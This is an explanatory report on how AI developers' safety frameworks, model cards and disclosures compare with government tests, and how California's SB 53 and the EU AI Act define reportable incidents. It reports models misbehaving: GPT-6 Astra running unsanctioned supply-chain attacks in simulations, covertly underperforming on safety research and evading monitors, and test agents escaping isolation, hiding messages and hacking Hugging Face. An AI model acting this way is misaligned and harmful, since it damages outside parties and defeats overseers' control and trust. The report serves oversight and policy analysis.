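Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), then in force, committed the company to a further risk assessment whenever a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. As Gallagher recounts, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had carried out additional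 safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

Gallagher measures the jump from Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%, a score also reported in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*. That compares a model without Deep Think mode to one with it. The closest earlier equivalent is the first Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 45.1% with code execution, according to Doshi (2025) in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*. The increase from that score is smaller but still very large.

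| Model or mode | Released | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, first version | December 2025 | 45.1%, with code execution |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | 12 February 2026 | 84.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without Deep Think | 19 February 2026 | 77.1% |

The last row undermines Google's first explanation. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later and called it the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the Deep Think results (*Gemini 3.1 Pro*). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think, so the new model alone accounts for about 46 of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the upgraded Deep Think. For that week, paying subscribers used a model that Google had not announced, while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

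Google's statement may have been partly true. Gemini 3.1 Pro is "based on" Gemini 3 Pro, and Google now treats versions that come mainly from the same original training run as one model. But the framework's promise was about later versions of a model, so this defence doesn't explain why the old evaluations would still apply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, reports that Google corrected its first statement, then maintained that the framework did not strictly require new tests but said it had run some and would share them.

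Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made a better argument for Google while people still believed that Deep Think ran on the old model. He pointed out that a model's abilities depend on how much computing power a user devotes to each answer, so anyone willing to pay could build a system around Gemini 3 Pro that outperformed Deep Think. If so, developers should test each model once with a very large computing budget, and a new mode that only uses more computing power would not need its own assessment. Mowshowitz replied that if outsiders could match Deep Think, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro in such a setup from the start, and if they could not, Deep Think needed its own tests. A mode that makes computationally intensive reasoning easy to use also gives more people access to it. METR's example framework would have avoided much of this argument, because it requires developers to reassess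 a model after material changes to its capabilities, its configuration, or the tools and access it has.

The results were fairly reassuring. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode, in which the model reached no critical capability level (CCL). It stayed below the alert thresholds in every area except cyberattacks, where its predecessor had already crossed the threshold. Deep Think did not improve the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and once Google accounted for the extra computation, the model performed considerably worse with Deep Think than without it.

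Some other results had risen noticeably. The average score on a set of AI research tasks went from 1.04 to 1.27, on a scale adjusted to human performance. In one task, the model cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. It also passed three tests of situational awareness almost every time, though no earlier model had passed them consistently. These gains make it hard to argue that the old evaluations were enough.

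Google gives the results "as of February, 2026" but doesn't give dates for the tests. If it finished them before 12 February, as its second statement implies, it kept its promise to assess the model but published the results a week late. If it finished them afterwards, it broke the promise. Either way, the delay may matter under SB 53 if the Deep Think upgrade counted as a new or substantially changed model that needed a transparency report at release. Whether it did depends on how much Gemini 3.1 Pro differs from Gemini 3 Pro, and the law is unclear on this point.

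Fortune (2025) reported that Google had also released an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a model card, saying that it had done the safety tests before the release and that the card was "forthcoming". In August 2025, Google published a separate card for an earlier version of Deep Think (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 2025), so it had already treated Deep Think as a product that needs its own safety report.

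Two months after the dispute, Google narrowed the promise. In version 3.0, Google said it would reassess a model after a material change in capability because such a change *might* undermine its reasons for considering the model safe. In version 3.1, that explanation became a second condition. Google now reassesses a later version only if it has materially improved *and* Google believes the improvement could materially undermine those reasons. Under the new wording, Google could have defended the February release by saying it did not believe this. In the framework's version history, Google mentions only "more detail on our risk management process", so readers have to compare the two texts to find the change.

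### xAI's limit on lying

xAI made a promise that was much easier to check. In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on the MASK test a condition for deploying a model. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and then explicitly contradicts it.

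Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for the company's new coding model. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it teaches the model to answer every request that doesn't show clear harmful intent. The company said the result did not "currently pose serious concerns", since the model was for coding and xAI did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant.

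Gallagher summarises this as a claim that the threshold did not apply to the model, but xAI never mentions the threshold or its risk framework in the card. The framework contains no exception for coding models, and elsewhere in the card xAI acknowledges that people can use the model for general chat and says it ran the tests for that reason. As Gallagher also argues, loss of control may be a greater danger in a coding agent, which acts on a user's files, than in a chatbot.

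xAI had one possible justification. At the end of the framework, it wrote that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identified, such as when offering a model with dangerous hacking skills to trusted users who would use it defensively. xAI did not invoke this clause for Grok Code Fast 1, and the case doesn't resemble the example.

Scores on MASK are easy to misread because a model can avoid lying without being honest, by refusing, evading the question or having no consistent belief. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, AI Lab Watch cites Grok 2, an older model that lied on 63% of questions, answered honestly on 14% and did neither on the remaining 23%. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had an "honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". The threshold limits dishonesty, so the comparison makes sense only if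 49% is the dishonesty rate. If it were the honesty rate, the dishonesty rate could be anything up to 51%, and a reader could not tell whether the model had passed.

The broken rule is better evidence of how xAI treated its commitments than of how dangerous the model was. AI Lab Watch argues that MASK mainly measures whether a model will lie when instructed to support a conclusion, which has little to do with whether it would pursue goals of its own. It also considers a limit of 50% far too high. However, xAI published the number that showed it had broken its rule, so its disclosure was accurate even though it did not keep its commitment.

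At the time, no law required xAI to keep that promise. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported the breach the week Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, and noted that the new law would make companies follow their own policies. xAI (2025) published a new framework on 31 December, the day before the law took effect, and wrote that it complied with SB 53.

The next version, effective 30 June 2026, is also aimed at Europe. xAI (2026) adopts the EU Code's four risk areas and much of its vocabulary, so xAI, like Google, now appears to use one text for both regimes. The company commits to releasing a model only if the risks are acceptable, and refers to risk tiers for each area. But the sections on loss of control and on deciding which risks are acceptable contain no named benchmark or number, so a dishonesty rate of 71.9% would not break any rule in them.

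The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, gave xAI a failing grade and found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to the decision to deploy a model. The new version partly addresses that gap by making acceptable risk a condition of release. Without a published limit, though, outsiders can no longer compare a test score with the rule, as they could in August 2025.

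### Meta and Microsoft

In California, Meta and Microsoft have the same duties as Google for any model they train above the compute threshold. These duties apply to the company that develops a model, so Microsoft doesn't have to report on the OpenAI models it sells to its customers.

Both companies have published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta's with more detail on how it identifies risks and models threats. It moved Meta from sixth place to fourth, though with a grade of only D+, and recommends that the company make its thresholds measurable and establish a way to audit whether it follows the framework. The institute did not grade Microsoft. Fortune noted complaints in 2025 that Meta's report on its Llama 4 model was short and lacked detail.

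The companies differ more in Europe, where Microsoft signed the whole EU Code and Meta signed none of it. Microsoft has therefore committed to sending the AI Office a full report on each model the Code covers, including an assessment of harmful manipulation, while Meta can show that it complies with the Act in another way.

Microsoft's signature matters less to the European public than to the AI Office. Microsoft will not always have to publish even a summary of its European documents, and Meta has not committed to publishing any. Europeans may learn most about both companies from what they publish for California, though that material need not cover manipulation. If Microsoft left manipulation out of a European model report, the AI Office could cite a specific commitment that the company had broken. With Meta, the office would first have to establish that the Act itself required an assessment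 of manipulation.

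## Do reports to international bodies, investors and government testers agree with the model reports?

Developers also describe their safety work to the OECD and to shareholders, and government institutes publish their own tests of the same models. Anyone can compare these accounts with a system card, though they serve very different purposes.

### Answers to the OECD

In April 2025 the OECD posted the first answers to its Hiroshima Process questionnaire, from 20 organisations (OECD, *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*). It has since put the first-round total at 25 (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all took part (Hersey 2025, *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’*).

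The questions ask about a company's general practice, so the answers rarely concern one model. In its report of 22 April 2025, Google (2025) said it uses independent experts to assess risks and gave Gemini 1.5 as an example. Outside groups, including a government body, had designed their own tests of that model, some working full-time and others a day or two a week. Google did not name the groups or give their results.

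Gemini 1.5 was more than a year old by then. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro the month before, at first without a model card, and its OECD answer did not show whether outsiders had tested that model. In another answer, Google wrote only that it "may" use outside evaluators to judge how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level. Its "yes" therefore describes its usual practice without committing it to outside testing for the most severe risks.

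The questionnaire asks whether a company uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. Google answered only "Yes". In its further comments, it described feedback buttons for users, a 24-hour security team, and an agreement to share information about threats with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It called its incident management "mature" but described no incident and gave no deadline for dealing with one. Model cards are a poor check on such an answer because developers usually write them before the public has used the model.

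Google's answers also differ slightly from its framework. Google listed self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), hacking, harm to children and persuasion as examples of the risks it tests for, but not biological weapons, which its framework covered. The two documents do not conflict, because Google introduced the list with "such as".

The OECD's own analysis, announced that September (OECD, 2025), was fairly positive. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing. Hersey noted that the reports varied widely, partly because the questionnaire was loosely structured, and that companies often cited EU law as an influence on their practices. The OECD relied on the companies' own descriptions of themselves. According to the scheme's disclaimer, OECD staff do not review or verify the answers before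 posting them, and taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

Under version 2.0 of the questionnaire, organisations can submit reports at any time, so there will be no distinct second round to compare with the first. The OECD hopes to attract a wider range of organisations. Two companies' answers may describe models from different years, so readers will have to match the dates before comparing the answers.

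### What companies tell investors

Companies' annual reports contain some of their gloomiest statements about AI, and American securities law encourages such statements. The SEC requires a listed company to describe the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 also protects a company from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if it gave meaningful warnings alongside them. A company therefore has little to lose by naming a risk, and doing so may help it in court. It does not have to estimate how likely the risk is.

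A company offering shares to the public for the first time must include the same kind of section in its prospectus. Investors can sue over a materially false statement there without proving the company meant to deceive them, which gives an AI start-up even more reason to list every risk its lawyers can identify.

In a model report, the developer has the opposite incentive because it is usually explaining why a release is acceptable. A company can therefore sound worried in one document and confident in the other without contradicting itself.

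Meta published its annual report for 2024 and its Frontier AI Framework within a few days of each other. In the annual report, filed in January 2025, Meta warned that generative AI exposed it to risks involving harmful content, misinformation, bias, copyright and cybersecurity, and that it could not guarantee that outsiders would use its openly shared models properly. In the framework, published in early February, it addressed cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and promised to stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk.

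The two lists overlap only on cybersecurity. They differ in scope, since a copyright ruling can cost shareholders money without endangering anyone's life. The warning about outsiders is still useful to readers of the framework, because Meta cannot take back a model's weights once it has shared them. The framework's protection therefore depends heavily on Meta assessing the model correctly before release.

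Microsoft warned in its annual report for the year to June 2024 that inadequate AI practices by Microsoft or others could lead to incidents that harm individuals, customers or society. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has warned since its annual report for 2018 that AI products could raise ethical, technological and legal problems and damage its brands. Warnings this general are almost useless for checking a model card, because they remain true whether or not a particular Gemini model has crossed one of Google's alert thresholds.

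Investor filings are more informative when a company describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In early 2018, for example, Google discovered a bug that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. In two quarterly reports that year, its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over those statements, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. Facebook, now Meta, faced a similar claim over the misuse of its users' data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and in 2024 the Supreme Court let the case continue.

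The same test would work for AI. If a company writes in a filing that its models *could* act outside their instructions, a reader can look for earlier incidents in which they did. If there were any, the filing might be misleading even if every sentence in the company's system cards was accurate.

### Astra's supply-chain attacks

Government tests allow a closer comparison because they concern a named model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. OpenAI summarised the results in its system card that day, and AISI published its own account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), on 28 September.

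A *supply-chain attack* reaches its target through software the target relies on, for instance by hiding malicious code in a free program that many companies use. AISI tested whether Astra would try this without being asked. It gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra could reach, so it could not harm anyone. AISI also turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

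In some runs, Astra created fake identities, made useful contributions to a simulated open-source project to win its developers' trust, and then tried to get malicious code accepted. According to the system card, AISI told OpenAI that this out-of-scope behaviour occurred in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention the internet. The count fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked the user for permission first, but it sometimes went ahead after only automated messages.

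The two accounts agree about what Astra did, but OpenAI's card gives AISI's counts for Astra alone, leaving out the finding that Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Yet the comparison with Sol is central to OpenAI's case for the release. In its short safety overview, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope".

| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
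|---|---|---|---|
| Retries or evades a blocked command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks an off-limits server during a very hard hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in simulated office work, without a confirmation policy | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsifies data labels in simulated research | Apollo Research | 36 of 100 | 17 of 10,000 |
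| Attacks outside targets; internet not mentioned | AISI | Lower than Astra | 60 of 499 |
| Attacks outside targets; internet ruled out | AISI | Not given in the card | 2 of 500 |

These results can all be true, since each test involves a different temptation. Astra may have learned to respect barriers it runs into while still assuming that anything nobody has forbidden is allowed. The fall from 12.0% to 0.4% fits that explanation. The result for the off-limits server fits less well, because Astra left the server alone even though no explicit rule protected it. OpenAI built that test after its models' July breakout and says its training penalised cheating on other tasks. Astra may have learned to leave test equipment alone without learning the same restraint towards strangers' software.

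Another possibility is that Astra attacked because it had detected that the targets were fake. Its reasoning often included this idea and sometimes identified mistakes in the simulation. AISI didn't know how much this influenced Astra's behaviour and was running further experiments. It also warned that models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

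OpenAI's claim about scope is therefore not false, but it rests on OpenAI's own tests, and a government test of similar quality suggested the opposite. The one-page overview omits AISI's findings. Under the classification used earlier, this is a difference of detail, because the full card includes them. But the omission is significant, because many more people will read the overview than a card with more than fifty figures.

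OpenAI may not have had the comparison with older models when it released Astra, but it did not list the comparison as an addition in any of the card's September change-log entries, even though the last came a day after AISI's post. The separate overview also seems not to have been updated along with the card. In the card's summary, OpenAI refers readers to the limitations of its alignment tests, including the model's awareness of being tested, but that sentence is missing from the same paragraph in the overview.

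The reported attack rates also differ. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, gives a figure more than twice the 12.0% in the card. Chance cannot explain the gap, because with 499 independent runs the margin of error is only about three percentage points either way. The two figures must come from different scenarios, model versions or definitions of an attack. Any of these would make the mismatch a false alarm, and a change in the test is quite plausible because AISI is still running experiments. OpenAI or AISI could settle the matter with one line reconciling the figures.

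### Sabotage, hacking skill and the summer incident

In the same round of testing, AISI placed Astra in a simulated AI company, asked it to help with safety research, and found no sabotage and very few refusals. Two months later, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported that Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which also affected red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), as Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*.

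AISI's finding was not wrong. It looked for sabotage in a simulation, and a model that quietly makes less effort may leave nothing that looks like sabotage. AISI had also cautioned that it tested only a small range of bad behaviour. The November result matters more for OpenAI's reassurance in September that its evidence of Astra evading monitors came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so. In November, OpenAI had found a case in which Astra evaded monitors without being told to.

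Apollo Research was the most cautious of the outside groups. It found that Astra very rarely falsified labels, as the table shows, but sometimes repeated its false claims when a human asked about them. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting, Astra voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, and OpenAI included that conclusion in the card.

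The accounts of Astra's hacking ability agree much better. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in the company's main suite, compared with 34 for Sol. OpenAI gives the same numbers in the card. This shows that OpenAI copied the result correctly, but not that an independent replication would produce the same result.

OpenAI's conclusion was, if anything, more alarming than that of Irregular, the outside tester. In Irregular's tests, Astra did not successfully attack a fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI nevertheless rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, partly because of its own experiments. In one, Astra spent 29 hours building a working attack on a web browser, then another 12 hours adapting it after experts noticed that the test version lacked some protections. In its post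 about the decision, OpenAI added that the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

A later government test supports the higher rating. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) used a simulated company network. Experts had reviewed the network's security design, and AISI had not planted a way in. Both Astra models solved it with their safeguards off. On this evidence, OpenAI had not overstated the danger to make its product sound impressive.

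AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In late 2024, when both institutes had other names, they published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. According to AISI's list of its work, they published a joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found it less capable at hacking than the leading American models. A separate government publication is valuable even when the results are unsurprising. For GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, the American testers' observations appeared in OpenAI's system card, where OpenAI chose what to include.

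Accounts of the same test can appear to disagree because they count different things. On 28 July 2026, during a hacking exercise with live internet access, AI agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, while OpenAI reported 19 events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. A single run can contain several events, so the totals are compatible. Both accounts attribute most of the activity to another company's model, which Civil Service World identifies as Anthropic's Mythos 5.

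The companies and the institute also describe the conditions in similar terms. OpenAI points out that AISI had switched on internet access and disabled the model's cyber classifiers, and AISI's *Incident Report* calls the conditions "deliberately permissive". But the episode makes OpenAI's preferred comparison, that Astra is better aligned than Sol, less reassuring, because Sol had gone after real targets weeks earlier.

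### What Anthropic found inside its own company

Outsiders know least about how developers use models internally. The fullest public evidence comes from Anthropic's Risk Reports, which its voluntary policy has required since February 2026. The second report, published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers the period up to mid-July.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, lists the three main threats the report covers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Hacking by human users is not one of them, because the reports follow the voluntary policy, which has no threshold for it.

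Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It wrote that the evidence could still support the old rating but that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It also changed a rating after the fact. For eleven months, the platforms on which contractors assess Anthropic's models had run without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, though that figure doesn't show that any contractor asked for help with a weapon.

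Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) did not disclose the gap, which was still open when the report came out. Anthropic now acknowledges that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has corrected its rating of the biological and chemical risk in February from "very low" to "low".

The two ratings do contradict each other, and this came to light because Anthropic corrected itself. It apparently did not know about the gap in February, so the first rating looks like an honest mistake. But it was a basic mistake, because a company cannot reliably rate the risk from its models without a complete list of where people use them.

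The gap also seems to conflict with Anthropic's promise, in its February policy, to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic specified that these include classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. The policy allows exemptions for trusted users, with access controls. Anthropic could perhaps argue that contractors qualified, but it would be harder to argue that it had deliberately exempted people on a platform it had overlooked in its own risk assessment.

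A second failure weakens that defence further. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic about misuse on the same platforms. The company confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that gives software access to a model. They used it for unassigned work and reached models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, The Next Web reports. The February report came too early to cover the tip, but it could have covered the platforms' weaknesses if they had been considered.

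Comparing Anthropic's public documents would not have revealed either problem, because its policy, February report and system cards could all have omitted the same problem and still agreed with each other.

METR, an outside reviewer, had found a different weakness in the February report. It examined the section in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, along with material that Anthropic had not published. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that claim. This is a criticism of the argument, and the risk may still have been very low.

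METR published two versions of its review in May. One assessed the report as METR had received it, and the other took account of changes that Anthropic was expected to make. METR (2026) recommends the first version and explains how the two differ. Without that explanation, someone comparing the updated report with the first version might think METR had criticised passages that did not exist. By August, Anthropic's rating for automated research was "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. The ai.rud.is post describes this rating as unchanged, but the report METR reviewed gave it as "very low". The two accounts conflict unless Anthropic had revised the February report in between.

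Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind after reading the second. In *Anthropic Risk Report* he writes that Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose, and that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. He sensibly adds that the report is reassuring only if Anthropic is not leaving out the worst. The same reasoning applies to its competitors. A company that has published no such failures may have had none, or may not have looked for any.

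OpenAI's account of its internal use of Astra is much shorter. In the system card, OpenAI describes encrypting the model's weights, monitoring all its work with tools, and running alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it. OpenAI also says it paused any work that did not comply with the new safeguards until that work complied. The public overview covers the safeguards but leaves out the pause. Neither document gives the number of paused projects or how long they had been running. The pause shows that some work with these models began under weaker protection, but because the safeguards were new, it is not evidence that OpenAI had broken an earlier rule.

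OpenAI also leaves two caveats from the card out of the overview. In its simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. In the card, OpenAI describes this result as mainly a signal about risk from internal use, not a direct measure of safety for the public, who use the model for different work. It also reports that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. In the overview, OpenAI mentions neither point and presents the halved rate as a reason for confidence in a public release.

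## Why can one incident count as reportable in one place and not in another?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, but California said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The EU and California define a reportable incident differently, so a developer that doesn't report an accident can be breaking the law in one place but not the other.

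### Two definitions of an incident

Compulsory reporting of AI incidents is recent. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted it for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed with SB 53. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the four kinds of *critical safety incident* that developers must report:

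1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

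The fourth kind, deception, is the only one that can occur before anyone suffers harm. The law firm Goodwin (2025) quotes a further condition that the deception must demonstrate a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The second kind depends on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that a *serious incident* under the EU AI Act is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to the death of even one person or serious harm to someone's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper also notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which companies have criticised.

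Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU Code of Practice sets deadlines for this reporting and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of reportable events.

| Regime | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days |
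| SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

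California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The Code's deadlines run from when a signatory learns that its model was involved. Signatories must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

*CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* (Fine) describes the European definition as much broader than California's. The European definition does cover a much broader range of harms. But a model that deceives its developer without hurting anyone could fall under SB 53's fourth kind of reportable incident and still not be a serious incident in the EU, so each definition covers some incidents that the other doesn't.

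### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had given its agents a very difficult set of hacking exercises in a test environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. It had also reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident.

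Agents stuck on these exercises found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. They then searched other companies' systems for the answers. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. They copied some private test data held by Hugging Face into a public dataset.

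According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials.

The public statements came out over three months:

- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts.
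- On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack, and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.
- On 28 July, OpenAI added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the break-in, and a few more during other tests.
- On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.
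- On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.
- By 9 September, California had said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.
- On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI had reported the break-in to the AI Office.
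- On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also hacked outside organisations.

### Why California did not require a report

Three of SB 53's four tests clearly support the state's answer. The first concerns model weights. OpenAI's accounts describe stolen credentials and data but no theft of a frontier model's weights, and even that would have counted only if someone had been hurt as a result.

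The second test concerns catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaped their developer's control, and both acts appear in SB 53's definition of that risk. But the definition also sets a threshold of more than 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, and nothing in the public record suggests the incident reached it.

The break-in also fails the third test, even though OpenAI lost control of its models in the ordinary sense. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

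California's answer is more open to dispute on the fourth test, which requires no injury. Each part of it needs checking against the facts:

- *Deception against the developer.* The agents forged administrator credentials on OpenAI's own systems and hid messages where OpenAI would not expect them. A lawyer could describe this as deception, or as ordinary hacking that deceived only machines.
- *Getting around controls.* The agents plainly did this, because OpenAI had set up the environment to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another.
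- *Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.* The break-in happened during an evaluation of hacking skill. But OpenAI had designed it to find out whether models could attack the assigned software, not whether they would attack OpenAI. Some of the earlier escapes happened during training, when the exception for evaluations would not apply at all.
- *Materially increased catastrophic risk.* OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. Safety experts told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, that the models seemed to have reached the Critical level in OpenAI's voluntary policy. California could reply that a model can be very good at hacking without making an attack on the scale of SB 53's definition much more likely.

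California's conclusion is therefore reasonable, but the state could have read the fourth test more broadly. In that case, OpenAI would have had to report by 4 August, 15 days after it connected its agents to the break-in. The 24-hour deadline would not have applied, because nobody's life was in imminent danger.

Other lawyers also saw a gap in the law. Within weeks of the break-in, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the incident showed a need for better rules on sharing information.

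### Did the EU require one?

OpenAI notified the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to, partly because they disagree about which models the AI Act covers. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason, and the model that did most of the damage was an unreleased prototype.

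The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, disagrees, arguing that OpenAI must report serious incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol because it is a released product available in Europe. The testing exemption would not block this argument if Sol was already on the European market when its agents acted. The dates are worth checking because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that same month. But Sol played a smaller part in the incident, so if only its actions counted, OpenAI would have had to report the copying of some test data but not necessarily the main attack.

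The exemption also does not apply to testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. OpenAI never planned a real-world test, but Hugging Face's servers were real. If the exemption still applied, a developer could avoid having to report an attack on another company just because it had not intended the attack.

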